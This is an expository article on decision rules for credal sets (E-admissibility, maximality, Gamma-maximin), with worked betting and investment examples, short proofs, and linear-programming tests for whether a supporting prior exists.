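# E-admissibility, maximality and Gamma-maximin: when a choice made with a set of probabilities has a single prior behind it

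## What is a credal set, and how do the three rules choose?

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result of each choice depends on facts the chooser does not know. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The chooser gives each way the world might be a probability, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds these up for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. This requires exact probabilities, but someone with thin or conflicting evidence may see no good reason to call an event's probability 0.3 rather than 0.35, or even 0.6. One response is to use a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set.

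A credal set is a set of probability functions. These functions may favour different options, so the set alone may not settle a choice. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing with a credal set, including E-admissibility, maximality and Gamma-maximin. When the set contains a single probability function, all three rules amount to maximising expected utility. When it contains more than one, only E-admissibility, of the three, requires the chosen option to have the highest expected utility under at least one function in the set.

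### States, options and priors

A decision problem has a list of states, which are descriptions of how things might be, and exactly one of them is true. An option is a list of payoffs, one for each state, and the menu is the set of options available in that decision. Payoffs are measured in utility, a scale on which getting 0.4 for certain is exactly as good as a 40 percent chance of 1 and a 60 percent chance of 0.

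A prior is a single probability function over the states: it gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Under a prior $p$, the expected utility of an option $X$ is the sum of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of the state in which it comes:

$$EU_p(X) = \sum_s p(s)\,X(s)$$

This formula uses the same $p$ for every option, which is legitimate only if the probabilities of the states do not depend on which option the person chooses. This assumption is called act-state independence. It holds for a bet on tomorrow's rain, but fails for a town deciding whether to strengthen a dam if one of the states is "the dam bursts", since strengthening the dam makes that state less probable. Redescribing the states sometimes fixes the problem. For example, the town could use the height of the worst flood this century, which does not depend on what it does to the dam.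 Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, explicitly makes this assumption for simplicity, and all the definitions below rely on it.

### From one prior to a set of them

A credal set, written $\mathcal{P}$, contains every prior that a person treats as permissible for working out expected utilities. If all the person is willing to say about an event E is that its probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the credal set holds every prior with $p(E)$ in that range. Each option then has a range of expected utilities in place of a single one. The smallest is its lower expectation and the largest is its upper expectation:

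$$\underline{EU}(X) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} EU_p(X), \qquad \overline{EU}(X) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} EU_p(X)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one prior from the set and together represent one person's beliefs. The person's definite opinions are those that all the members share.

Most of the theory assumes that the credal set is closed and convex. A closed set includes its own boundary, so a smallest and a largest expected utility exist. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two priors in it. Levi defends convexity by arguing that someone torn between two priors should not rule out any compromise between them in advance. Critics have doubted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* points out that Levi never explains very clearly why weighted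 averages are the right compromises, and that averaging can fail to preserve a judgement on which both priors agree. Suppose one prior gives each of two events probability 1/3, another gives each of them 2/3, and both treat the events as independent. The halfway average gives each event probability 1/2 but gives both happening together 5/18, rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. This problem does not arise with only one uncertain event, because a convex set is then just an interval of probabilities.

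### The three rules

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare the three rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. $M$ denotes the menu.

An option is E-admissible (the "E" stands for expectation) if it has the highest expected utility on the menu, or ties for the highest, under at least one prior in the credal set. Such a prior is called a supporting prior for the option.

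$$X \text{ is E-admissible if there is a } p \in \mathcal{P} \text{ such that } EU_p(X) \ge EU_p(Y) \text{ for every } Y \in M$$

An option is maximal if no single other option on the menu beats it under every prior in the credal set.

$$X \text{ is maximal if for every } Y \in M \text{ there is a } p \in \mathcal{P} \text{ such that } EU_p(X) \ge EU_p(Y)$$

The two formulas differ only in the order of their quantifiers. E-admissibility requires a single prior under which $X$ has at least as high an expected payoff as every rival, while maximality allows a different prior for each rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but a maximal option need not be E-admissible. Peter Walley, the statistician most often associated with maximality, used a slightly stricter version, which also excludes an option if some rival has at least as high a payoff in every state and a higher payoff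 in at least one. The difference matters only when some prior in the set gives a state probability zero.

Gamma-maximin is the rule of picking the option whose lower expectation is highest. (Gamma is a traditional symbol in statistics for the set of priors.)

$$X \text{ is a Gamma-maximin choice if } \underline{EU}(X) \ge \underline{EU}(Y) \text{ for every } Y \in M$$

An option is E-admissible if some member of the committee ranks it top. It is maximal if there is no single alternative that every member prefers to it. Gamma-maximin assigns each option the lowest score any member gives it, then chooses the option with the highest assigned score. The first two rules often permit several options without ranking them, while Gamma-maximin ranks all the options and usually selects one.

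When the credal set holds only one prior, $q$, all three rules reduce to maximizing expected utility. An E-admissible option is then one that does best under $q$, and a maximal option is one that no rival beats under $q$, which is the same condition. Gamma-maximin also picks an option that does best under $q$, because the lowest expected utility across a set with one member is just the expected utility under $q$. When the set contains every prior, an option's lowest expected utility equals its worst payoff in any state, so Gamma-maximin becomes the older rule of maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case.

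All three rules also forbid choosing an option if another available option has higher expected utility under every prior in a closed credal set. An example from Schervish and colleagues shows why the set must be closed. Suppose option A pays 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, option C pays 0.4 for certain, and the credal set contains every prior with $0.4 < p(E) \le 0.75$. A has higher expected utility than C under every prior in the set. But A's expected utility can be arbitrarily close to 0.4, so Gamma-maximin, which compares options by the lower limits of their expected utilities, treats the two as equal.

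### A, B and C

The standard example in which the three rules choose differently adds a third option to the previous two and widens the range of priors. Schervish and colleagues use it, and it recurs in Teddy Seidenfeld's work on the subject. A pays 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, B pays 0 if E happens and 1 otherwise, and C pays 0.4 either way. The credal set contains every prior with $p(E)$ between 0.25 and 0.75, inclusive.

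| Option | Payoff if E | Payoff if not E | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $p(E)$ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | $1 - p(E)$ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A graph can show the verdicts, with $p(E)$ on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and expected utility on the vertical axis. A is a line rising from 0 to 1, B is a line falling from 1 to 0, and C is a flat line at 0.4. A and B cross in the middle, at height 0.5. The highest line is B to the left of the crossing and A to the right, which together form a V. C lies entirely below the V. The credal set is the vertical band between $p(E) = 0.25$ and $p(E) = 0.75$.

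An option is E-admissible if its line forms part of the V somewhere inside the band. B's line does so for $p(E)$ from 0.25 to 0.5 and A's from 0.5 to 0.75, so both are E-admissible. C is not E-admissible, because at every $p(E)$ the better of A and B has an expected utility of at least 0.5, and C's is at least 0.1 lower than that option's.

Gamma-maximin depends only on the lowest point of each line inside the band. That point is 0.25 for both A, at the left edge, and B, at the right edge. C stays at 0.4, so Gamma-maximin picks C, the only option that E-admissibility rules out.

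Maximality permits all three options. It would rule out C only if a single option beat C at every prior in the set, and neither A nor B does. C beats A when $p(E)$ is between 0.25 and 0.4, and it beats B when $p(E)$ is between 0.6 and 0.75. No prior makes C better than both, so E-admissibility rules it out, but maximality compares C with only one option at a time. A and B are permitted because each beats both other options at some priors in the set.

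Whether the rules permit C depends on its payoff and on the width of the range. Had C paid 0.5, its line would have touched the bottom of the V, and C would have been E-admissible with exactly one supporting prior, the one with $p(E) = 0.5$. If C still pays 0.4 but new evidence narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.75, A beats C under every prior, so C is no longer maximal. Gamma-maximin switches to A, whose lower expectation has risen to 0.45 while B's is still 0.25. E-admissibility still permits both A and B, since B does better than A under priors between 0.45 and 0.5. As Troffaes observes, shrinking the credal set never adds an option to the E-admissible or maximal ones, whereas Gamma-maximin can select an option it had previously rejected, as it does here. If the range shrinks to the single value 0.3, the expected utilities of A, B and C are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, and every rule selects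 B.

### Six bets on a coin

The disagreement also arises in examples less symmetric than that of A and B. Troffaes gives one with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | yes | yes |
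| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | no | yes |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | no | no |

Bet 2 is best when the chance of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 is best from there up to two thirds, and bet 1 is best above that. Bet 5 has the same role as C. It pays the same either way and has the highest lower expectation, so it is the Gamma-maximin choice, but it is not the best bet under any prior, though this time the margin is small. The best available expected utility is lowest when the chance of heads is 0.4. Bets 2 and 3 both have an expected utility of 2.40 there, only 0.05 more than bet 5 pays for certain.

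Maximality rejects bet 6 because bet 1 has a higher expected utility at every permitted chance of heads, by 0.188 at one end of the credal set and by 0.02 at the other. Comparing ranges of expected utility would not rule out bet 6, since its range, from 0.93 to 2.78, overlaps the range of every bet that survives. Maximality compares two options under the same prior, for each prior in turn, and their separate ranges do not show how they compare under each one. In the earlier example, A and B have identical ranges, even though one is at its best exactly where the other is at its worst. This is one reason to work with a set of priors and not just a lower and an upper expected utility for each option.

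### Where the rules come from

The idea of E-admissibility is older than the name. Troffaes traces it to page 114 of I. J. Good's 1952 article "Rational Decisions". Schervish and colleagues find another precursor in Leonard Savage's discussion of how a group with differing opinions should decide. Levi gave the rule its present form in his 1974 essay *On Indeterminate Probabilities* and developed it in his 1980 book *The Enterprise of Knowledge*.

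Gamma-maximin comes from statistics, where it is usually stated in terms of losses instead of gains and called Gamma-minimax. In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin argued for choosing by lower expected utility. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the rule. These are conditions on a person's preferences that hold exactly when the person ranks options by their lower expectation over some closed and convex set of priors.

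Maximality has had several names. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, credits the word to Amartya Sen's 1970 book on social choice and notes that he had earlier called such options "E-undominated". Walley adopted Sen's word in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). That book was for a long time the fullest treatment of the subject and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a large part of why people now call it "imprecise probability".

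### Imprecise and indeterminate probability

The label "imprecise" is unfortunate in one respect, because Levi had been using the word since the 1970s for something he wanted to distinguish from credal sets. Two people may both put the probability of E between 0.25 and 0.75 and mean quite different things.

One of them has a single probability for E, or is at least committed to having one, but cannot say exactly what it is. Introspection is too coarse, or nobody has asked enough questions to pin the number down. Levi calls this person's probability imprecise. The set of priors is then a list of rival hypotheses about one unknown number. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, calls this the "black box" reading, borrowing a metaphor of Good's: one prior sits inside the box, and observers can only narrow down which. (Whether Good himself believed in a real prior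 inside the box, or only found it handy to calculate as if there were one, is unclear.)

The other person fully knows their own beliefs. They conclude that the evidence does not warrant any single number, and they decline to rule out any prior in the range. Levi calls this person's probability indeterminate. Every prior in the set is permissible, and none is secretly the correct one. This is the reading behind the term "credal set". Levi holds that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes be in this state.

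Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, uses the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti to show how an interval can be merely imprecise. De Finetti held that a rational person is committed to exact probabilities, but he also proved a theorem about people who have not yet worked all of them out. Suppose a person has settled on probability 0.25 for "E and F" and 0.25 for "neither E nor F", and has not considered E by itself. Consistency then allows $p(E)$ to be any value from 0.25 to 0.75, but no other. On de Finetti's view, the interval means only that the person has not yet worked out the single probability they are committed to.

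Levi uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn to illustrate how the distinction affects choice. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You first choose between winning $100 if the ball drawn is red and winning $100 if it is black. You then make a separate choice between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people prefer red in the first choice and black-or-yellow in the second, but no single prior fits both preferences. The first requires the probability of black to be below that of red, which is 1/3. The second requires the probability of yellow to be below 1/3, which puts black above 1/3 because the two probabilities sum to 2/3.

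If you have a single prior that you cannot quite identify, at least one of those preferences conflicts with it, and you can know this without identifying it. If your probability is instead indeterminate, your credal set gives red a probability of 1/3 and black any probability from 0 to 2/3. Both bets in each choice are then E-admissible, so you may take red in one choice and black-or-yellow in the other. Different priors support the two picks, and on Levi's account you need not use the same prior for both.

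The contrast also affects whether a person may choose option C. Levi discusses a menu with the same structure and points out that a person with a single unidentified prior should not choose the safe option when all three are available. Wherever the prior lies in the range, A or B does better under it, so the person can be sure that C is a mistake without knowing which of the others is right. That argument doesn't apply to a person whose probability is indeterminate, because there is no hidden prior for C to conflict with. Levi thinks this person should not choose C either, but he needs a further argument to show it, and Walley, Gärdenfors and Sahlin all disagree with him.

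## Which rules guarantee a prior in the set behind each choice?

E-admissibility guarantees a supporting prior by definition. Maximality and Gamma-maximin do not, as option C showed. Troffaes proves that all E-admissible options and all Gamma-maximin choices are maximal. He also proves that choosing optimistically, by highest upper expectation, always gives an E-admissible option. The proofs are short, and comparing them shows why this optimistic rule guarantees a supporting prior but the cautious Gamma-maximin rule does not.

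### The proofs

The first result follows from the definitions. If $X$ is E-admissible, its expectation under its supporting prior is at least as high as every rival's. No rival can then have a higher expectation than $X$ under every prior in the set, so $X$ is maximal.

For Gamma-maximin, suppose that $X$ has the highest lower expectation on the menu and that some option $Y$ nevertheless beats it under every prior in the credal set. Because the set is closed, it contains a prior $q$ at which $Y$'s expected utility is at its lowest. Then

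$$\underline{EU}(Y) = EU_q(Y) > EU_q(X) \ge \underline{EU}(X)$$

The strict inequality holds because $Y$ has a higher expectation than $X$ under every prior, including $q$. The last step holds because the expectation of $X$ under $q$ is at least its minimum over the set. So $Y$ has a higher lower expectation than $X$, which contradicts the starting assumption. Therefore no such $Y$ exists, and $X$ is maximal.

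Troffaes reaches the same result by a slightly different route, through the difference between two options' payoffs. $Y$ beats $X$ throughout a closed credal set exactly when the lower expectation of $Y - X$ is above zero, and

$$\underline{EU}(Y - X) \le \underline{EU}(Y) - \underline{EU}(X)$$

If $X$ is the Gamma-maximin choice, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the left-hand side is too. The two sides can differ a lot, because $X$ and $Y$ may have their lowest expectations at opposite ends of the set. In the coin example, bets 1 and 2 have lower expectations of 1.12 and 1.20, a difference of 0.08, but when the chance of heads is 0.28, the expectation of bet 1 is 1.76 less than that of bet 2.

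Neither result holds in reverse. C is maximal but not E-admissible, and A and B are maximal but Gamma-maximin rejects them both.

### Why optimism passes and caution can fail

The optimistic rule, Gamma-maximax, picks the option with the highest upper expectation. Let $X$ be that option and let $q$ now be a prior at which $X$ reaches its upper expectation. For every rival $Y$,

$$EU_q(Y) \le \overline{EU}(Y) \le \overline{EU}(X) = EU_q(X)$$

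Under $q$, a rival's expectation is at most its own maximum, which is no higher than $X$'s maximum. So $q$ is a supporting prior for $X$. With the six bets, the optimist takes bet 2, whose upper expectation is 2.88, and the supporting prior puts the chance of heads at 0.28.

The same argument does not work for Gamma-maximin. Let $X$ be the Gamma-maximin choice and $q$ a prior at which $X$ does worst. Each rival has a minimum no higher than $X$'s, but under $q$ a rival may do much better than its minimum and so beat $X$. For example, C has a higher minimum than either A or B, but whenever one of those two does badly, the other does well.

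An intermediate attitude is possible. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes a rule due to the economist Leonid Hurwicz that scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, and calls the weight on the worst case the pessimism index. Applied to a credal set, with pessimism index $\alpha$, the score is

$$\alpha\,\underline{EU}(X) + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{EU}(X)$$

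A choice made this way is always maximal, because an option that beats another under every prior has both a higher minimum and a higher maximum. Whether the choice has a supporting prior can depend on $\alpha$. With the six bets, the rule picks bet 2 when $\alpha$ is below 1/7, bet 3 when it is between 1/7 and 5/6, and bet 5 when it is above 5/6. Bets 2 and 3 are E-admissible and bet 5 is not, so on this menu only a very pessimistic person makes a choice with no supporting prior. The threshold varies by menu, and with A, B and C it is 0.7.

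E-admissibility guarantees a supporting prior but can leave several options open. Gamma-maximax also guarantees a supporting prior, but it returns a single option. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) group it with Gamma-maximin and the Hurwicz rule, which also return a single option.

### One prior for all rivals, or one for each

Maximality allows a different prior for each comparison between an option and a rival. *Nonlinear Desirability Theory* (Miranda and Zaffalon, 2022) defines a weaker rule, interval dominance, under which an option survives if its upper expectation is at least as high as every rival's lower expectation. This allows two priors within the same comparison, one for the option and another for the rival. Denœux thinks the resulting set of permitted options is arguably too large for that reason. Every maximal option survives interval dominance, since a rival whose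 lower expectation exceeded the option's upper expectation would beat it under every prior. Bet 6 also survives, although it is not maximal.

When the menu has only two options, E-admissibility and maximality are the same rule, because a prior that supports an option against its only rival supports it against the whole menu. Gamma-maximin choices are always maximal, so they too have a supporting prior when there are two options. For example, Gamma-maximin picks C from a menu of A and C and from a menu of B and C, and C has supporting priors in both cases. When all three options are available, C has no supporting prior, because no prior favours it over both A and B.

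A person's choices between pairs of options, even when each has a supporting prior, therefore do not show whether the same choice from a larger menu would have one. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi makes the general point about his own rule that comparing options two at a time is not always enough to evaluate a choice.

On a finite menu, the rules can disagree only if at least three options are maximal. If only one is maximal, it beats or ties every rival under every prior, so it is E-admissible. Suppose exactly two are maximal, $X$ and $Y$. For each remaining option, at least one of these two beats it under every prior, so the best option under any prior is $X$ or $Y$. Because $X$ is maximal, it does at least as well as $Y$ under some prior. Under that prior, $X$ also does at least as well as every other option, so it is E-admissible. The same argument applies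 to $Y$.

Denœux has an example in which this saves some work. An investor chooses among five stocks, whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. He discards one stock because it never pays more than another and sometimes pays less. The other four pay as follows.

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 |
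| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 |

The evidence assigns a probability of 0.4 to scenario 1 and 0.1 to scenario 3. A further 0.2 may be split between scenarios 1 and 2 in any proportion, and the last 0.3 may be split among all three. Stock 2 beats stocks 3 and 4 under every such prior, though its margin over stock 4 can be as small as 0.4. Only stocks 1 and 2 are maximal, so both must be E-admissible. Stock 1, which looks the weaker of the two, has the highest expected payoff when the three scenarios have probabilities 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Its expected payoff is then 31.4, against 30.2 for stock 2, 23.2 for stock 4 and 2.8 for stock 3.

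### What happens to bet 5

With the six bets, four options are maximal, so the rules can disagree. The table below gives the expected utilities, where $p$ is the chance of heads and lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The last column gives the values of $p$ at which each bet would be best if $p$ could take any value from 0 to 1.

| Bet | Expected utility | $p = 0.28$ | $p = 0.40$ | $p = 0.60$ | $p = 0.70$ | Verdict | Best when |
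|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4p$ | 1.12 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.80 | E-admissible, maximal | $p$ from 2/3 to 3/4 |
| 2 | $4 - 4p$ | 2.88 | 2.40 | 1.60 | 1.20 | E-admissible, maximal | $p$ up to 0.4 |
| 3 | $2 + p$ | 2.28 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 2.70 | E-admissible, maximal | $p$ from 0.4 to 2/3 |
| 4 | $3 - 2.5p$ | 2.30 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 | rejected | never |
| 5 | $2.35$ | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximal, Gamma-maximin | never |
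| 6 | $4.4p - 0.3$ | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.34 | 2.78 | rejected | $p$ from 3/4 up |

(Troffaes lists bet 1 as the best one at every chance of heads above two thirds. That is right only up to 0.75, where bet 6 overtakes it. The slip makes no difference to his verdicts, since the credal set stops at 0.70.)

Someone who takes bet 5 gives up expected utility under every permitted prior. The loss is smallest, at 0.05, when $p$ is 0.4, and it grows to 0.53 at one end of the range and 0.45 at the other.

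Bet 5 is still maximal, because for each rival there is a prior in the set under which bet 5 does at least as well. It does at least as well as bet 3 when $p$ is at most 0.35, and at least as well as bet 2 when $p$ is at least 0.4125. It beats bet 4 under every prior in the set, and beats bets 1 and 6 under many of them. But no single prior supports bet 5 against all its rivals, because $p$ cannot be both at most 0.35 and at least 0.4125. Raising the certain payment would narrow the gap between these bounds, and at 2.40 it would close, leaving $p = 0.4$ as the only supporting prior.

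A shortfall of 0.05 from E-admissibility may matter less than a larger one. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a rule that lets the chooser set how far a maximal option may depart from E-admissibility and still be acceptable. They also propose measures of how E-admissible an E-admissible option is, based on the size of the set of priors that support it. A simple version for the three E-admissible bets is the share of the interval from 0.28 to 0.70 that supports each one, which is 63 percent for bet 3, 29 percent for bet 2 and 8 percent for bet 1. These shares do not make bet 3 the right choice, because a credal set assigns no probabilities to its own members, but they do show that some bets could lose their supporting priors much more easily than others if the range narrowed.

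Some uses of these rules leave little reason to keep bet 5. *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022) uses E-admissibility and maximality to make predictions when the data do not identify a single probability distribution. Both rules are appealing because the predictions they return must include the best one if the true distribution lies in the credal set. The paper describes maximality as the more conservative rule because it returns at least as many predictions and sometimes more. The extra predictions are not needed for that guarantee, because the E-admissible options already include a best option for every distribution in the set, and an option like bet 5 is not best under any of them. Someone who wants to keep bet 5 needs a different reason, such as its steady payoff.

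Bet 5 also determines whether bet 4 is maximal, even though neither is best under any prior. Bet 5 is the only bet that beats bet 4 at every permitted chance of heads. Without it, bet 4 would be maximal, because it does slightly better than bet 3 when $p$ is 0.28, slightly better than bet 2 when $p$ is 0.70, and better than bets 1 and 6 over much of the range. In contrast, removing an option that is never best from a finite menu does not change which of the others are E-admissible, since the best options under each prior stay the same. Here, the E-admissible options would still be bets 1, 2 and 3. Gamma-maximin would switch from bet 5 to bet 3, which is best under some prior in the set.

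### Best under no prior, or best only under excluded priors

Bets 4, 5 and 6 lack a supporting prior for two different reasons. No prior makes bet 4 or bet 5 best, so neither would be E-admissible even if the credal set included every value from 0 to 1. Bet 6 is best when the chance of heads is 0.75 or more, but the credal set excludes those values. A person who thought the chance could be as high as 0.8 would have a supporting prior for choosing bet 6.

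The difference matters to an observer who sees the choice but does not know the chooser's credal set. If the chooser takes bet 6, they may be more confident of heads than the observer assumed. But no prior makes bet 5 maximise expected utility with these payoffs and this menu, so an observer who sees someone take it has to conclude that the chooser follows a rule other than E-admissibility, or that the observer is wrong about the payoffs or the menu.

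Maximality keeps bet 5 and rejects bet 6. With two states and finitely many options, it always rejects an option that is best only under excluded priors.

The proof uses the graph from the A, B and C example, with the probability $p$ of one state along the bottom and each option's expected utility as a straight line. The credal set is an interval from $a$ to $b$. Suppose $X$ is best at some values of $p$, all of them outside that interval.

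1. The values of $p$ at which $X$ is best form one unbroken stretch. If $X$'s line is at least as high as another line at two points, it is at least as high everywhere between them. So the stretch cannot lie on both sides of the interval without covering the interval as well. Say it lies to the right, and that it begins at $c$, which is greater than $b$.
2. Just to the left of $c$, some other option $Y$ has the highest line. $Y$'s line meets $X$'s at $c$ and is above it immediately to the left.
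3. Two different straight lines cross at most once. $Y$'s line is therefore above $X$'s at every value of $p$ below $c$, and that includes the whole interval from $a$ to $b$.

$Y$ beats $X$ under every prior in the credal set, so $X$ is not maximal. If the stretch lies to the left of the interval, the same argument works with the directions reversed. For bet 6, $c$ is 0.75 and $Y$ is bet 1. Bet 1's lead over bet 6 is $0.4(0.75 - p)$, which is positive whenever the chance of heads $p$ is below 0.75.

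So with two states and a finite menu, if a maximal option has no supporting prior in the credal set, it has no supporting prior at all. The same is true of Gamma-maximin choices, since they are all maximal.

Step 2 of the argument requires a finite menu. With infinitely many options, the best option might keep changing as $p$ approaches $c$ from the left, so that no single option has the highest line for any distance to the left of $c$. If the credal set is closed, the menu doesn't have to be finite. $X$ is not best at $b$, the end of the interval nearest to $c$, so some option $Y$ beats it there. $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ at $c$, so $Y$'s advantage over $X$ decreases from left to right. That advantage is therefore even larger to the left of $b$, and $Y$ beats $X$ throughout the interval.

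So with two states, trouble can arise only when the menu is infinite and the credal set also lacks an endpoint. Schervish and colleagues construct a menu, for a related purpose, on which it does arise. The credal set contains every prior with $p$ above 0.2, but not 0.2 itself. The menu has one bet for each angle $\theta$ from 0 to 45 degrees, with expected utility

$$(p - 0.2)\tan\theta + 0.4 - 0.2\sec\theta$$

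At $\theta = 0$ the bet pays 0.2 for certain. This is the best bet when $p$ is 0.2 or less, but at any higher $p$ some bet with a small positive angle does better. Each of those bets has an expected utility below 0.2 when $p$ is close enough to 0.2, so none of them beats the certain payment under every prior in the set. The certain payment is therefore maximal, even though the credal set contains no prior under which it is the best bet.

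With three states, an option that is best only under priors outside the credal set can be maximal, even when the menu is finite and the credal set is closed. The priors fill a triangle instead of a line, so the region where an option is best can have a corner where two edges meet, and a different rival is better beyond each edge. A credal set just outside the corner may contain some priors under which the option beats the first rival and some under which it beats the second, but none under which it beats both.

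## How can you test for a supporting prior, and what does randomising change?

With two states, a graph shows whether an option has a supporting prior. With more states and a longer menu, you can use a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. When an option has no supporting prior, almost the same calculation finds a lottery over other options that has a higher expected utility under every prior in the credal set. If such lotteries are on the menu, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options.

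### The test

The unknowns are the probabilities of the states. To test an option $X$, look for a $p$ that meets three conditions.

1. No probability is negative, and the probabilities add up to 1.
2. $p$ satisfies the constraints that define the credal set, such as $0.25 \le p(E) \le 0.75$.
3. $X$ does at least as well as each rival under $p$:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\bigl(X(s) - Y(s)\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } Y \in M$$

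The payoffs are known numbers, so the third condition is linear in the probabilities. Any $p$ that meets all three conditions is a supporting prior for $X$.

Option C, which pays 0.4 either way, has at least as high an expected payoff as A only if $p(E) \le 0.4$, and as B only if $p(E) \ge 0.6$. No number satisfies both, so no prior supports C, whatever the credal set.

Linear programming software needs a quantity to maximise, which these conditions lack. *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005) therefore lets the probabilities add up to a number $z$ of at most 1, and maximises $z$. The option has a supporting prior exactly when the maximum is 1. For C, $0.4z$ must be at least both $p(E)$ and $p(\text{not } E)$. Adding these two conditions gives $0.8z \ge z$, so $z$ cannot be above 0 and C has no supporting prior.

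Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, give an example with three states and five options, here called plans. State 1 has a probability between 0.10 and 0.35, state 2 between 0.20 and 0.40, and state 3 between 0.35 and 0.65. The last column gives one supporting prior for each plan that has any.

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | A supporting prior |
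|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4.3 | 6.45 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.65 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.7 | none |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.2 | 5.1 | none |

Plan 3 resembles C. It pays the same in every state and is the Gamma-maximin choice, but this time the safe option has a supporting prior. Under the prior in the table, plans 1 and 2 have expected utilities of 4.9 and 4.85, and plans 4 and 5 do worse still. Plans 4 and 5 are not even maximal. Plan 3 beats plan 4 by at least 0.3 under every prior in the set, and plan 2 beats plan 5 by at least 0.05. (Kikuti and colleagues print the largest advantage of plan 4 over plan 3 as 3/10. It should be −3/10, which is what their verdict requires.)

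Checking only the corners of the credal set can miss a supporting prior. Utkin and Augustin suggest in a footnote that, if you know the corners, you can find all of an option's supporting priors by averaging the corners at which it is best. Bet 3 in the coin example is a counterexample. The corners are chances of heads of 0.28 and 0.70. Bet 2 is best at the first and bet 1 at the second, so the shortcut would reject bet 3, even though bet 3 is best from 0.4 to two thirds. Utkin and Augustin's main program does not rely on this shortcut.

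### How much work it takes

Checking E-admissibility takes fewer linear programs than checking maximality, even though it compares an option with the whole menu at once. For a menu of $n$ options, E-admissibility takes $n$ programs, one per option. Maximality requires a lower expectation for the difference between each option and each rival, and each of these takes its own program, for a total of up to $n^2 - n$. With 100 options, that is 100 programs against 9,900. The programs for E-admissibility are larger, since each includes a condition for every rival, so the saving in time is proportionally smaller than the reduction in the number of programs.

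Kikuti and colleagues credit the basic idea to Kyburg and Pittarelli, who did not discuss how much computation it would need. It then went unused until Kikuti's group and, independently, Utkin and Augustin arrived at it.

Before applying either rule, Troffaes suggests a quick filter by interval dominance, which compares only lower and upper expectations. This may save little work, since it removes only plan 4 of the five plans and only bet 4 of the six bets.

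All of this assumes a finite list of states and a credal set defined by linear constraints. Such constraints can express bounds on probabilities and judgements such as "state 1 is no more probable than state 2". Judging two events to be independent adds a nonlinear constraint, because it involves multiplying unknown probabilities, and Kikuti and colleagues need slower methods for such judgements.

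### If no prior supports an option, some mixture beats it

A mixture selects among other options by a lottery with known chances. Its expected utility under any prior is the average of theirs, weighted by those chances. Tossing a fair coin between A and B has an expected utility of

$$\tfrac12\,p(E) + \tfrac12\,\bigl(1 - p(E)\bigr) = 0.5$$

whatever $p(E)$ is, so it beats C's 0.4 under every prior. Troffaes finds a similar lottery against bet 5, which pays 2.35 for certain. Take bet 2 with a chance of one fifth and bet 3 with a chance of four fifths. The expected payoff is 2.4 if the coin lands heads and 2.4 if it lands tails.

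Schervish and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that such a lottery always exists if the credal set is closed and convex. When an option has no supporting prior in the set, some mixture of the options that do have one has a higher expected utility under every prior. (The theorem also covers open credal sets if the menu is finite.) So there is a simple proof whichever way the test comes out. A supporting prior shows that an option is E-admissible, and a mixture that beats it under every prior shows that it is not. Anyone can check either proof by arithmetic, without running the program again.

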